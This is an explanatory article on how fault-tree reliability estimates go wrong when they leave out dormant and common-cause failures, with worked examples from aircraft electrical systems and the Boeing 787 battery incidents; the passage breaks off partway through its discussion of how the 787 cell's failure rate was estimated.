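# Dormant and common-cause failures left out of fault-tree reliability estimates

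## How a fault tree turns component failures into one probability

A fault tree is a diagram for working out how a system can fail and how likely that is. The engineer starts from one unwanted event, such as the loss of all electrical power on an aircraft, and traces it back step by step to the failures of individual parts. Given a failure probability for each part, the engineer can then calculate the probability of the unwanted event. Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015), in *Fault tree analysis*, trace the method to Bell Labs, where engineers introduced it in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile. Analysts now apply it to power plants, aircraft and data centres.

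Engineers calculate the probability of catastrophic failures because these failures are too rare to measure directly. Aviation regulators require them to be "extremely improbable", which means less than one in a billion per flight hour on average, and no manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours. Individual parts fail often enough to have known failure rates, and a fault tree combines those rates into a probability for the whole system. That probability will be too low if the tree omits a failure that stays hidden until the failed part is needed (a dormant failure), or a single cause that disables several backups at once (a common-cause failure). Either omission can make the estimate too low by a factor of thousands.

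According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home early in the Apollo project. The result was so low that the agency gave up on quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and in 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the handbook on which NASA later based its own.

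### Gates and minimal cut sets

A control computer might have a main power supply and a standby battery that takes over if the main supply fails. The computer loses power only if both fail. "Computer loses power" is the top event, the unwanted system failure whose probability the analyst uses the tree to calculate. The analyst draws an AND gate beneath it, which means that every input to the gate must occur for the event above to occur. The two inputs are "main supply fails" and "battery fails to take over".

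Now suppose that one fan cools both power sources, and that both overheat and shut down if it stops. The analyst adds a level to the tree. The main supply fails if it has an internal fault OR the fan stops, and the same is true of the battery. The output event of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its input events occurs. The internal faults and the stopped fan are basic events, which the analyst does not break down into further causes.

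Stamatelatos and colleagues advise taking these steps one at a time and looking only for the immediate cause at each level. In their example, unit D sends no signal to its neighbour. An analyst who jumps straight to "D received no input" misses the possibility that D received its input but was itself broken.

A stands for an internal fault in the main supply, B for an internal fault in the battery and C for a stopped fan. The tree's top event, loss of power, occurs if (A or C) and (B or C), which Boolean algebra simplifies to (A and B) or C. The system therefore loses power if both sources fail internally or the fan stops. Engineers call {A, B} and {C} the minimal cut sets, meaning combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event and in which every failure is needed. A and C together would also cut the power, but that combination is not minimal because C alone is enough. Even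 before assigning probabilities, engineers can use the minimal cut sets to find single points of failure, which are the sets with only one member. Here, the fan is a single point of failure even though the system has two power sources.

The numbers come next. For an OR gate,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and when both probabilities are small the last term hardly matters, so analysts usually drop it. For an AND gate,

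P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has occurred. If the two events are independent, A's occurrence makes no difference to B, so P(B | A) is just P(B) and the analyst may multiply P(A) by P(B). Without independence the multiplication has no justification. In the extreme case where B always follows A, the probability of both is P(A), however small P(B) may look on paper.

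Putting the two gates together gives the formula that most fault-tree software uses, the sum-of-products approximation. Multiply the probabilities of the events within each minimal cut set, then add up the products:

P(top event) ≈ Σ P(event 1) × P(event 2) × … , with one product for each minimal cut set.

Adding the probabilities of the separate combinations of failures is accurate to within about 10% when each basic event has a probability below 0.1, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues. If A and B each have a probability of 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) over some period of operation, and C, the fan failure, has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the computer loses power with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and the fan accounts for 99% of that total.

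Large trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, so the software often discards those whose failure probabilities multiply to less than a cut-off such as 10⁻¹². This is harmless if the products are right. But when four or five failures share an unnoticed cause, their product can be tiny even though the true probability that they occur together is much larger, and the software will discard the combination before anyone has looked at it.

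### Dormant failures and the time between checks

A part that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour fails within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is below about 0.1. For the main supply, t is the length of the flight or shift, because its failure is immediately evident (an active failure).

The battery is harder to assess because nobody draws power from it in normal running, so it can break down in March without anyone knowing until the main supply fails in November. Aviation rules call this a latent failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, defines a latent failure as one "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". The relevant figure for such a part is its unavailability, the probability that it has already failed when it is needed. Unavailability depends on the exposure time,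 which is how long a failure can be present before a check finds it.

Suppose that mechanics check the battery every T hours and replace it if it is dead. At a time t after a check, the probability that it has failed is about λt. This climbs in a straight line from zero just after one check to λT just before the next. The main supply may fail at any point in between, so the figure to use is the average height of the line:

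average unavailability = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

Stamatelatos and colleagues give the same formula for standby components, plus a term for a component that starts but then fails while running.

Ignoring the fan, suppose the main supply and the battery each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in eleven years of continuous service. The rate at which the computer loses power is the main supply's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the battery is already dead.

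| Hours between battery checks | Average unavailability of the battery | Loss of power, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The parts are the same in every row and so is the tree. Only the maintenance schedule differs, and it moves the answer by a factor of ten thousand. (At 10,000 hours λT has reached 0.1 and the straight line overstates a little. The exact average gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.)

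These figures count only the cases in which the battery fails before the main supply. If the battery must also carry the load to the end of a one-hour mission, it can fail after the main supply too, which adds about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ with hourly checks. This doubles the top row of the table but barely changes the bottom row, because with long intervals between checks, nearly all the risk comes from the battery already being dead when the main supply fails.

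A worked example in the FAA's guidance shows the same effect. The tree has seven minimal cut sets and assumes flights of 2.5 hours. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is just inside the one-in-a-billion standard. Nearly half of the total comes from the combination of an active failure, with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a dormant failure, with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and an exposure time of 1,000 hours. Increasing that exposure time to 10,000 hours raises the total to about 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, well outside the standard, even though the components' failure rates are unchanged.

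The FAA's tree uses λT for dormant failures, whereas the derivation above gives λT/2. The FAA's value is the unavailability on the last day before a check, which is twice the average, so the guidance is conservative on this point.

A subtler mistake arises when there are two dormant parts. Give the computer two standby batteries, and let the mechanics check both on the same day. It is tempting to take the average unavailability of one battery, λT/2, and square it, which gives (λT)²/4. But the quantity wanted is the average of the product, and the product at time t is (λt)²:

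(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3.

So squaring the average gives an answer that is a quarter too low, because both batteries are checked on the same day and become more likely to be dead as the time since that check grows. If one is dead, the last check was probably some time ago, which makes the other more likely to be dead too. Their failures are therefore not independent once the analyst averages over time, even though neither battery affects the other. With three batteries, the correct figure is (λT)³/4, while cubing the average gives (λT)³/8, which is half the true value.

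Staggering the checks more than removes the effect. If the mechanics check each battery halfway between checks of the other, the pair's average falls to 5(λT)²/24, about 37% below the same-day figure, with no extra work.

### One cause, several failures

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues give examples such as check valves (one-way valves) installed backwards and never tested afterwards, and several valves left in the wrong position after maintenance. Their other examples include a weak material in every turbopump of a type, and vibration or moisture that reaches all the redundant units together.

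Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a wrong calibration procedure. The coupling factor is what the components share that exposes them all to that fault, such as their design, software, maintenance crew or room. Engineers usually build redundancy from identical units, which have nearly everything in common.

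An analyst who knows of a shared cause, like the fan, can add it to the tree as its own event, but this works only if the event has the same name on both branches. Suppose the analyst writes "cooling lost to main supply" on one branch and "cooling lost to battery" on the other, as two separate events of probability 10⁻⁴ each. The algebra can't merge them, so each branch has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻³, and the AND gate multiplies the two to give about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Although the tree includes every failure with the right probability, the true figure is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, more than eighty times higher.

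Many shared causes never make it onto anyone's list, and for these analysts add an allowance. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the most common one, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. It splits the failure rate into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

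The same split works for a failure probability Q. Two redundant channels can both fail because each has a fault of its own, with probability ((1 − β)Q)², or because a shared cause strikes them both, with probability βQ. Adding these gives

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ.

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability 10⁻³, and a fraction β = 5% of those failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail independently is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, and the probability that a shared cause disables both is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the pair fails with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would have given 10⁻⁶, about a fiftieth of that.

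Adding a third channel shrinks the independent part to less than 10⁻⁹ but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the total falls only from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, an improvement of under 2%. An engineer who multiplied the channels' failure probabilities as if they were independent would have expected the third channel to make the system a thousand times safer. Stamatelatos and colleagues make the same point with three components and a β of only 1%. In their example, the probability of failure from the shared cause is one in a hundred thousand, compared with one in a billion from independent failures.

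For channels with dormant failures and regular checks, Rausand and Lundteigen combine the beta factor with the averages derived above:

average unavailability of the pair ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With λ at 10⁻⁵ per hour, β at 5% and a check every 10,000 hours, the independent and shared terms are nearly equal, at 3.0 × 10⁻³ and 2.5 × 10⁻³. Checking every 1,000 hours reduces the independent term by a factor of 100, to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, but the shared term by only a factor of 10, to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. More frequent checks therefore increase the proportion of the remaining risk that comes from shared causes, so leaving those causes out understates the risk by a larger factor.

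β is often the least certain number in the calculation. Where field data are lacking, analysts rely on expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions and produces values from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 runs from 0.1% for the best marks to 30% for the worst. Rausand and Lundteigen find that the scores in IEC 61508 "seem a bit arbitrary", and they object that a plant can correct one or two of its weaknesses without changing its β. For the pair of channels above, a β of 0.5% gives 6 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 10% gives 10⁻⁴, a seventeenfold spread. Even the lower value is six times what simple multiplication gives, so a rough β is much better than leaving the term out, which is equivalent to setting β to zero.

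The model can also be too gloomy. It rests on the assumption that a shared cause always disables every channel, and Rausand and Lundteigen report that in practice often only some of them fail. A refinement called the multiple beta-factor model halves the shared term for three channels of which any one is enough, and multiplies it by 0.3 for four. On that reckoning the third channel brings the probability down from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which may well be worth paying for. (The alpha-factor model also distinguishes shared failures by how many components they reach.)

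Another alternative treats shared causes as random shocks, each of which can disable any number of channels. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example with three channels, a yearly check, shocks at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a 20% chance that a shock disables any given channel. All three channels then fail in only 0.8% of shocks. Those shocks contribute 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the system's average unavailability, while independent failures contribute 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Shared causes therefore make up over 90% of the total, even though most shocks leave at least one channel working.

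Cascade failures are easy to confuse with common-cause failures. In a common-cause failure, one outside cause makes both components fail, and each would have failed whatever happened to the other. For example, two pumps might fail because the same mechanic fitted the wrong seal to both. In a cascade, the first failure causes the next or makes it more likely, often by adding load or heat, as when one pump stops and the other burns out under the doubled load.

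Suppose each pump fails by itself with probability 10⁻³, and a pump that has to carry the whole load fails with probability 0.1. Either pump may fail first, so the probability that both fail is about 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, two hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected if the failures were independent. Common causes and cascades both raise P(B | A), so people tend to lump them together, but they need different remedies. Separate rooms, separate crews and different designs weaken a common cause, but they don't stop a cascade between pumps that can't carry the full load alone. To prevent a cascade, the designer has to make each pump strong enough to carry that load or isolate the two so that the trouble cannot spread.

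Rausand and Lundteigen write that common-cause failure has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. The definition they consider perhaps the most comprehensive, by Smith and Watson (1980), explicitly excludes cascading failures. The FAA, however, asks aircraft makers to consider cascading effects whenever they look for common causes. This is sensible because a single burst or leak can start both a common-cause failure and a cascade.

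### Three errors and their direction

The calculated probability can be too low if the analyst omits a failure from the tree, assumes too short an exposure time for a dormant failure, or treats two events as independent when they share a cause.

Omitting a failure always lowers the result, because every minimal cut set adds to the sum. The shortfall is roughly the probability of the missing cut set, which the analyst cannot estimate from the rest of the tree. If the analyst overlooks the fan, the tree gives 10⁻⁶ for a system whose true figure is about a hundred times higher. Omitting a safeguard, such as the chance that the crew notices a fault in time, makes the result too high.

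Assuming too short an exposure time also lowers the calculated probability. The probability of a cut set is proportional to the exposure time if the set contains one dormant failure, and to the square of that time if it contains two. An analyst can make this mistake by assuming a check before every flight when mechanics check once a year or, less obviously, by assuming that the check would find the failure. The FAA defines exposure time as the period between when an item was last known to be working and when it is next known to be working. If the yearly inspection does not exercise the failed part, the exposure time continues past the inspection, possibly for the life of the machine.

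If the analyst misses a shared cause, the calculated probability is too low at an AND gate and too high at an OR gate, where adding the two probabilities counts their overlap twice. The AND-gate error is much larger. If two events each have probability 10⁻³ and always occur together, the true probability at either gate is 10⁻³. The OR gate gives 2 × 10⁻³, too high by a factor of two, while the AND gate gives 10⁻⁶, too low by a factor of a thousand. Fault trees represent redundancy with AND gates, so unrecognised dependence makes redundant systems look safer than they are.

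The FAA treats any set of failures that an aircraft maker cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and a single failure must never be catastrophic. To show independence, engineers check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage nearby equipment. They also study outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and look for mistakes in design, installation or maintenance that could affect several units in the same way. They must do this qualitative work before multiplying the failure probabilities.

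Other assumptions in a fault tree are often conservative. Using λT where the average is λT/2 doubles the contribution of a dormant failure. Adding the products slightly overstates the total. The FAA usually wants analysts to assign a probability of 1 to conditions the aircraft is designed for, such as flying in cloud, even though many flights never encounter them. Under the "No Miracles Rule" of Stamatelatos and colleagues, the analyst may not assume that a second, lucky failure will interrupt a chain of faults. Where an aircraft maker cannot validate an important assumption, the FAA asks for extra conservatism in the analysis or the design. So one underestimated branch does not prove that the tree's total is too low. Someone has to recalculate the total or compare it with what happened in service. But most of these margins are modest, and a few factors of two will not make up for an underestimate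 by a factor of fifty or a thousand at an AND gate.

Errors in the failure rates can also make the estimate too high or too low. Analysts normally treat the failure rate λ as constant, which is too optimistic for parts that are wearing out. The data may also be sparse. A sample from the Space Shuttle's risk model, reproduced by Stamatelatos and colleagues, lists external leakage of a burst disk (a seal that gives way under excess pressure) at 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, with zero observed failures. The analysts attached an uncertainty factor of 15 to the median.

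### What a run without failures proves

A record of no failures is common in safety work, and it does carry some information. Suppose that a device goes through n independent trials and never fails, and that its true failure probability per trial is p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make the record very surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which a clean record would have had a chance of less than 5%, so the upper limit is the p that satisfies

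(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the probability of failure per trial. The true probability may be far lower, but a thousand trials are too few to establish that. Similarly, after H hours of operation without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/H per hour. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion per hour this way takes three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single machine.

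The trials also have to resemble the actual use. Three thousand successful starts with a battery charged that morning give an upper limit on the failure probability of freshly charged batteries, but almost no evidence about a battery that has sat untouched for 10,000 hours.

The rule also shows how much of a fault tree's result comes from evidence and how much from the independence assumption. To show that a channel's failure probability is at most 10⁻³, a manufacturer needs 3,000 failure-free trials of that channel, which is often affordable. To show directly that the probability of two channels failing together is at most 10⁻⁶, it would need three million failure-free trials of the pair. Multiplying the two channel figures gives 10⁻⁶ after a total of 6,000 trials, but if the manufacturer tested the channels one at a time, none of those trials could have revealed a cause that disables both.

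## An aircraft's three electrical channels that failed together more often than calculated

Years of airline service can reveal shared causes of failure that tests of single channels miss. *Common Cause Failures* (2008), notes by the consultancy R.G.W. Cherry & Associates for a course on aircraft safety assessment, gives the example of an airliner with three electrical generating channels.

Each channel failed on average about 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ times per flight, or once in 1,050 flights. If the failures were independent, the probability of all three channels failing on the same flight would be (9.5 × 10⁻⁴)³, or about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is once in 1.2 billion flights. In the service record, all three failed together several hundred times more often than that. At 300 times the predicted rate, it would happen once in 3.9 million flights. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would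 then lose all three channels on a flight about once every four years, compared with once in well over a thousand years if the failures were independent.

The consultancy does not name the aircraft or give the number of flights and total losses behind the comparison. Events this rare usually produce small counts. If the ratio of 300 came from three losses, for instance, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 60 to 900. Even a ratio of 60 would be enough to reject independence. Differences between the channels don't explain the gap either, because the product of three unequal failure probabilities is smaller than the cube of their average.

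The consultancy itself cubed the figure for one channel to show students what the simple theory predicts. It does not claim that the manufacturer certified the aircraft on the result. The example therefore measures the error in a textbook formula, and a real fault tree for the aircraft may have been more accurate.

### How small a shared cause is enough

The beta-factor model gives a way to work backwards from the ratio. At 300 times the prediction, the three channels fail together with probability 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, nearly all of it from shared causes. Dividing by the channel failure probability gives

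β ≈ (2.6 × 10⁻⁷) / (9.5 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.00027, or about 0.03%.

So the whole gap disappears if about one channel failure in 3,700 also disables the other two channels. Even if the true ratio were 900, β would be only 0.08%.

The next table applies the same β to systems with different numbers of channels, any one of which is enough.

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.027% | Ratio |
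|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 315,000 |

For n channels with failure probability Q, the ratio is roughly 1 + β/Qⁿ⁻¹, because only the independent term shrinks as channels are added. Ignoring a β of 0.03% would underestimate the risk by less than a third with two channels, but would leave out almost all of it with three.

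This β is far below the usual published values. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites hardware data that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. With a β of 0.07, the airliner would lose all three channels once in 15,000 flights, or once every six days across the imaginary fleet of 500. The published range doesn't fit an airliner's generators. One likely reason is that most single-channel failures, such as a worn bearing, can't spread to the other channels. Another is that generators run all the time, so their failures are noticed at once, while much of the published data comes from standby equipment. *Common Cause Failure Modeling* (Stott, Britton and colleagues) examines the generic factors that NASA analysts borrow from nuclear plants, and finds that the values depend on how those plants schedule their tests.

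A β of 0.03% is one explanation that fits. Another comes from a model by Hughes (1987), described by Littlewood, in which a component's failure probability varies with its operating conditions, including how well it is maintained. One channel's failure is then a sign that conditions are bad and that another channel is more likely to fail. If all the airliner's channel failures happened on the worst 6% of flights, each channel would fail with probability 1.6% on those flights. Across all flights, the three would fail together 300 times as often as the simple theory predicts, without any single event that disables them all.

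Under the first explanation, a given pair of channels fails together 1.3 times as often as predicted, and under the second, 17 times as often. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates reports that multi-channel failures in general were much more frequent than the theory predicted, which suggests either variation of this kind or causes that disabled two channels but not the third. The consultancy plots a similar pair of curves for aircraft hydraulic systems and also finds significant differences between theory and practice, but gives no ratio.

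### How channels come to fail together

The failure rates of identical parts rise together as the parts age. In one of the consultancy's examples, a component fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour when new and 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour after 10,000 flight hours. On a one-hour flight, the chance that it fails in both channels of a two-channel system rises from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 25 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of 6.25. If the rate climbs steadily, an analyst who uses its average over the 10,000 hours understates the double failure by about 6% and the triple failure by about 16%, so wear on this scale explains very little of a several-hundredfold gap. The effect would be larger for parts that wear out abruptly, or for a bad batch that fails soon after installation.

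Mechanics can also make the same mistake on every channel. On one test flight, just after take-off, the stall recovery system pushed the control column forward, which lowers the nose. Someone had wrongly set the wing slat microswitches in both of the system's channels, so the system behaved as if the slats were retracted.

Airbus' *Best Maintenance Practices for Redundant Systems* describes a double hydraulic failure on an A330 in airline service. The same people had replaced valves on two of its hydraulic systems at the same time, and on both they left in rubber rings meant only for transport and storage. A few days later, the rings leaked during cruise and the aircraft lost both systems, with the second warning about 30 minutes after the first. The crew diverted and landed safely. Airbus advises airlines to do such jobs at different times or, failing that, to give them to different people,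 and to have someone else inspect the work.

Channels that share a load are also open to cascade failures. For two channels, the consultancy multiplies the probability of a double failure by m, the factor by which the extra load raises the failure rate:

P(both fail) = λ₁λ₂mt²,

where t is the length of the flight in hours. With three channels there are two such increases, and each would have to be about seventeenfold to produce a ratio of 300. The consultancy believes that extra load almost always raises the failure rate, but its only worked illustration is a small transformer, so the size of m for a generator remains unknown.

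Some parts serve every channel. One crew switched off all the generating channels because the frequency meter that served them showed the supply frequency out of tolerance. The meter was later found to be faulty. A fault tree limited to generator failures would miss this, because the faulty meter did not affect the generators until the crew acted on its reading. Shared parts also lie between the generators and the equipment they feed. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFGS-87219B Appendix A*, a specification for aircraft electrical power, failures in the distribution system have cut off some or all electrical power on certain aircraft.

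Other causes come from outside the system. In 1998 a fire spread above the cockpit ceiling of a Swissair MD-11. About 13 minutes after the crew noticed a smell, the flight recorder began to record system failures in rapid succession, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board. A burst tyre can also throw debris through pipes and cables near the undercarriage.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a 1989 accident in which the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. The industry had argued that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that such a failure would not occur, and pilots had not been trained for it. The FAA still allows manufacturers to disregard a single failure under almost the same wording, but they may not use a probability calculation to justify doing so.

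Accidents like these confirm that redundant channels can fail together and show some of the ways it happens. Without a count of flights, they do not provide an independent rate to compare with the consultancy's ratio. Littlewood notes that direct evidence of common failures is by its nature extremely sparse.

### Faults already present at take-off

The simple theory also assumes that all three channels are working when the flight begins. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates points out that dormant faults can make this assumption false in most complex systems. The consultancy wants designers to reduce the number of dormant faults, then check for the remaining ones often enough. It doesn't estimate how much dormant faults contributed to the gap between the calculated and actual failure rates, but it considers common causes the primary reason.

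The arithmetic is consistent with that judgement. For unnoticed failures of one of the three channels to make total loss 300 times more likely on their own, that channel would have to be dead on about 28% of flights. At the channel's failure rate, that means about 750 flights between checks. A crew would be unlikely to overlook a dead generator for that long, but they might never notice a broken relay that operates only after another fault.

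The FAA's 2024 guidance sets two limits on catastrophic combinations of one dormant and one active failure. The dormant failures that could combine with any given active failure must have a total probability of no more than one in a thousand. Once a dormant failure is present, the active failures that could then complete the combination must have a total rate of no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The FAA's worked example meets the one-in-a-billion standard but breaks both limits, and its main dormant failure alone has a probability of four in a thousand.

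A fault that the airline knows about changes the calculation in the same way. An aircraft's minimum equipment list allows airlines to fly with certain equipment out of action. With one generator already out, the probability of losing the other two is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a thousand times the probability of losing three working generators. If airlines flew with one generator out on 1% of flights, the average probability of total loss would be more than eleven times the prediction, even if failures were independent.

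A United Air Lines Boeing 727 was in this condition when it left Los Angeles in January 1969. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that its No. 3 generator had been out of action for 42 flight hours, as the list allowed. During the climb the crew shut down the No. 1 engine after a fire warning, which also cut off that engine's generator. Soon afterwards the No. 2 generator's power failed too. The standby supply also failed or did not come on, according to the FAA's *Boeing Model 727-22C*, and the crew most probably became disoriented at night with instruments they could not read.

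The investigators could not determine why the aircraft lost all generator power. The evidence doesn't establish that the last generator failed because it was carrying the whole load, and in flight tests after the accident a 727 carried its design loads on one generator and on two. The NTSB declined to recommend that every 727 fly with all three generators working, because the fault in No. 3 had not caused the other failures. That reasoning is sound about causes, but it leaves out the loss of redundancy. With a third generator running, the loss of the other two would not necessarily have left the aircraft without power. The investigators recommended that backup power come on, automatically or by the crew's action, after the loss of all generators, and that the crew have working attitude instruments.

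### Different equipment, separation and the search for shared causes

Using different kinds of equipment is one defence against shared weaknesses. The BAe 146, a regional airliner, has two generators on its engines, a third on its auxiliary power unit (a small extra turbine), a fourth that runs on hydraulic pressure, and a battery. A design fault in the engine generators, or a mistake a mechanic makes on both, is unlikely to disable the other sources.

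In theory, different equipment can do even better than independence. In Littlewood's extension of the Hughes model, two channels A and B have failure probabilities that vary with conditions, and

P(both fail) = (average of p_A) × (average of p_B) + covariance of p_A and p_B.

For identical channels, the last term is positive whenever conditions vary, because the same conditions strain both. If A is more likely to fail in conditions where B is less likely to, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than the product of their individual failure probabilities. Littlewood warns, however, that engineers have very poor means of estimating this dependence from a design.

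Using dissimilar equipment adds weight or expense, or reduces performance or everyday reliability, because designers have usually optimised the first unit for the job and any different unit is a compromise. According to the consultancy, designers in most cases have to use similar equipment in every channel and rely on careful detailed design, maintenance checks and operating procedures.

Separating the channels protects them against outside events, but not against a mechanic who makes the same mistake in two places. Designers route channels apart from one another, away from likely fires and out of the path of debris. There is not always room for this near the undercarriage, and the designer may then have to estimate the risk from a model of tyre debris. In a typical model for a 100-seat aircraft, the fragment is a square as wide as the tyre and flies off within 10 degrees of the vertical.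 One manufacturer instead assumes a fragment of up to 3 kilograms and an angle of 15 degrees. The choice of model affects which pipes and cables count as exposed.

Engineers check for independence in three ways named by the FAA. In zonal safety analysis, they check each zone of the aircraft for threats to independence and for poor installation, such as badly routed wiring. In particular-risk analysis, they take one outside event at a time and trace everything it could damage, at once or in sequence. In common-mode analysis, they examine the failures that the fault tree treats as independent and look for a single error that could cause them all.

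For this last purpose, the consultancy suggests comparing the failures beneath each AND gate. The comparison will reveal a shared mechanic or meter only if the analyst has traced the failures back that far.

These studies identify causes, but assigning them probabilities is harder. Schedl, Floetzer and Wind (2014), in *Quantitative Aspects of Common Cause Failures and Review of Commonly Applied Models*, observe that engineers commonly assess shared causes qualitatively, but fewer understand their exact quantitative effect. Under FAA guidance, a calculated probability of one in a billion per flight hour is not sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

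## The Boeing 787 battery and the failure mode left out of its fault tree

During certification, Boeing estimated that a cell in one of the 787's lithium-ion batteries would vent about once in ten million flight hours. A cell vents when pressure inside it bursts a safety disc, releasing hot gas and electrolyte. Boeing delivered the first 787 in September 2011. By mid-January 2013 the fleet had flown only about 50,000 hours, and cells had vented in batteries on two aircraft within nine days of each other.

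The first failure was at Boston on 7 January, on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at the gate. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), cleaners found smoke in the cabin, and a mechanic saw two flames, about three inches long, at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit. The passengers and crew had already left, and the only injury was a firefighter's minor burn. Christopher Hart, the agency's acting chairman, said it was fortunate that the aircraft was on the ground with firefighters nearby, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire*.

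The second aircraft, an All Nippon Airways flight to Tokyo, was climbing through 32,000 feet on 16 January when the crew received a battery warning and noticed an unusual smell. They landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes later, and four people suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) attributes this incident to the main battery, the same model as the one at Boston.

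Each battery has eight cells in an aluminium case. In both incidents one cell overheated, probably because of an internal short circuit, and went into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up chemical reactions that release more heat. This then triggered thermal runaway in the neighbouring cells. GS Yuasa, a Japanese manufacturer, built the batteries for Thales, which designed that part of the electrical system for Boeing.

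### Two limits and 50,000 flight hours

Boeing's analysts classed a battery that vents with fire as catastrophic, which required a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They classed venting or smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷. Comparing both incidents with the stricter limit would overstate the error in the venting estimate by a factor of a hundred.

Two events in 50,000 hours is a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 400 times the venting limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the true rate had been at that limit, the expected number of events in that time would have been 0.005, and the probability of two or more about 0.005²/2, or 1 in 80,000.

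The ratio of 400 is rough. With only two events, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 1,400. Stopping the count just after the second failure also tends to inflate the rate, and the usual correction, which counts one fewer event over the same hours, gives a ratio of 200. Even a ratio of 50 would mean the estimate was far too low.

A third battery vented in January 2014 on a 787 parked at Narita airport near Tokyo. The Japan Transport Safety Board counts three events in under 250,000 flight hours, but Boeing had redesigned the battery after the first two, so that figure mixes two designs.

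| Record | Events | Flight hours | Rate per hour | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venting, original design | 2 | 50,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 400 |
| Venting, redesigned battery | 1 | about 200,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 |
| Venting, both designs | 3 | 250,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 120 |
| Fire, original design | 1 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |

The second row is based on a single event. A battery that just met the limit would have had a 2% chance of venting at least once in those 200,000 hours, so the record after the redesign is a warning sign, but much weaker evidence than the record before it.

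The last row, which uses the 10⁻⁹ limit, depends on what counts as a fire. Japanese investigators found that the Takamatsu battery had not caught fire. At Boston, the mechanic reported flames, but no firefighter did. If the mechanic was right, there was one fire in 50,000 hours, and even the lower end of the 95% interval is about 500 times the limit. A catastrophic event normally means the loss of the aircraft and several deaths. The Boston fire caused neither, but Boeing had classified that kind of event as catastrophic.

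### A failure rate from cells that had not failed

The 787 cell was new, so GS Yuasa had no service record for it. The company instead used the record of one of its large industrial cells, which had a similar structure and manufacturing process. About 14,000 of these industrial cells were in service, and GS Yuasa had received no reports of failures.

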